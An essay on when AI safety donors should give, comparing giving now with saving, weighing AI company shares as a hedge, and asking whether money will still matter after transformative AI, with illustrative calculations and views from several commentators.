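In December 2025 Kaufman gave a reason for even fairly small donors to hurry. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000. You could give it all now, or half now and half next year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's income by 9% if you gave it this year, but by only 1% if you gave it next year.

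If the good done rises with the square root of spending, a dollar given this year does about 3.2 times as much good as one given next year. Waiting would be worthwhile only if investments more than tripled within a year. Kaufman added that early gifts are especially useful when they prepare an organisation to use more money later, because he found when running a programme that growth takes time.

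The advantage of giving early depends on how much new money reaches AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone is committing about $1 billion this year. If new donors add $8 billion a year, a dollar given before they arrive does about three times as much good as one given afterwards, but only about 1.2 times as much if they add $400 million a year. Coefficient can also narrow the difference by spending faster before the new money arrives, as it has already done.

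Time to act on Kaufman's advice is running out. When he wrote, forecasters on a prediction market expected Anthropic to list its shares in about June 2027. The company listed in November 2026, so large gifts from employees could begin in spring 2027. A gift in December 2026 can still pay for recruitment before then.

Some recipients, such as METR and election campaigns, can't benefit much from the new money. An independent donor's dollar will probably keep more of its value there, so these groups are a good first place to look for anyone who can't give until late 2027.

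### AI shares as a hedge

Donors who save have to choose investments. Shares in AI companies should rise most if AI progress is fast, which is also when donors may need money most urgently. Forethought says investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable on short timelines. On longer timelines, a slump in AI could destroy the shares' value, or competitors could overtake those companies.

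Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A donor can buy AI shares that will be worth $300 if progress is fast and $20 if it is slow, or a broad investment fund that will be worth $160 either way. Both are worth $160 on average. If a dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, the AI shares do about 30% more good on average than the fund. If a dollar does only half as much good when progress is fast, the shares do about 30% less.

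If AI shares rise sharply, Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation will have far more to give, and there may be few good projects left to fund. If the shares crash, those donors will have much less to give while the field has more years of work to pay for. A donor from outside the industry can therefore add more protection by owning assets other than AI shares.

AI shares may still have a higher expected return, but MacAskill's figure of 10 to 100 times depends on markets underestimating AI. A sceptical reader on Manifund's site wrote that if people who expect an intelligence explosion could beat the market so easily, they should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. AI has beaten most forecasts, so markets may well be underestimating it. But a company can transform the world without its shareholders getting most of the benefit, because competition can push down its prices or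 governments can take control.

Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds it up. The objection applies most clearly to new shares, because the company gets the money. When a donor buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets nothing, and a purchase of ordinary size barely moves the price.

### Will money still matter after transformative AI?

All of these arguments for saving depend on what money will be able to buy later. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who donates to global health, saw reason to give now whether superintelligence goes badly or well. If it goes badly, ScienceMon won't be there to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, few people will need the help.

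Caleb Maresca replied that AI could replace most human labour without ending poverty. People's wealth would then depend mainly on what they had owned beforehand, and billions of people without jobs or savings might need help. Animals could also go on suffering in a world that was good for humans. In such futures, saved money might do more good than it would if spent now.

In the same discussion, Cook thought money most likely wouldn't be useful. He expected that people would probably lose control or die out, and suspected that most good futures would be too strange for today's fortunes to carry over in any simple way. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander likens trying to get rich now to living in classical Athens and trying to become its richest olive merchant.

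A small chance that money becomes very powerful later could still justify saving. Suppose a saved dollar will be useless in nine futures out of ten, and in the tenth will do 20 times as much good as a dollar spent today. On average, it does twice as much good as spending now. But nobody has evidence for the multiple of 20, and if it were 5, the saved dollar would do only half as much good on average as one spent now. Saving also depends on property rights surviving, and the donor would be competing with people whose AI fortunes had grown just as fast.

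Saved money is more likely to be useful in the period between the automation of AI research and the transformation of the world. That period might last years if computing power for experiments is scarce. Companies would still sell AI labour for ordinary money, and people could still influence the outcome. Jackson Wagner, another participant in the discussion, thought it would then be clearer which problems mattered most, though many more people would be working on them. He favoured spending while the future is still easy to influence.

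To prepare for that period, a donor can give part of the money now to teams that build tests, learn to direct AI agents and negotiate access to the companies' models, and keep a reserve to pay for the AI labour once it is good enough. The donor has to be able to spend the reserve within days. Shares that the donor can't sell for a year would be no use if the period lasted only six months.

Ordinary savers face a simpler version of the same problem. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes how Kaufman and Julia, who had given away half of their income since 2014, drew on their savings to give 81% of it in 2025. Kaufman thinks these savings will improve their own lives only if the world stays fairly normal, which he finds increasingly unlikely. He also thinks they should now stop paying into their retirement accounts. But they own two-thirds of their house, earn rent from part of it,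 and would have about $1 million left after paying off the mortgage. Someone without those assets would suffer much more if AI took longer than expected.
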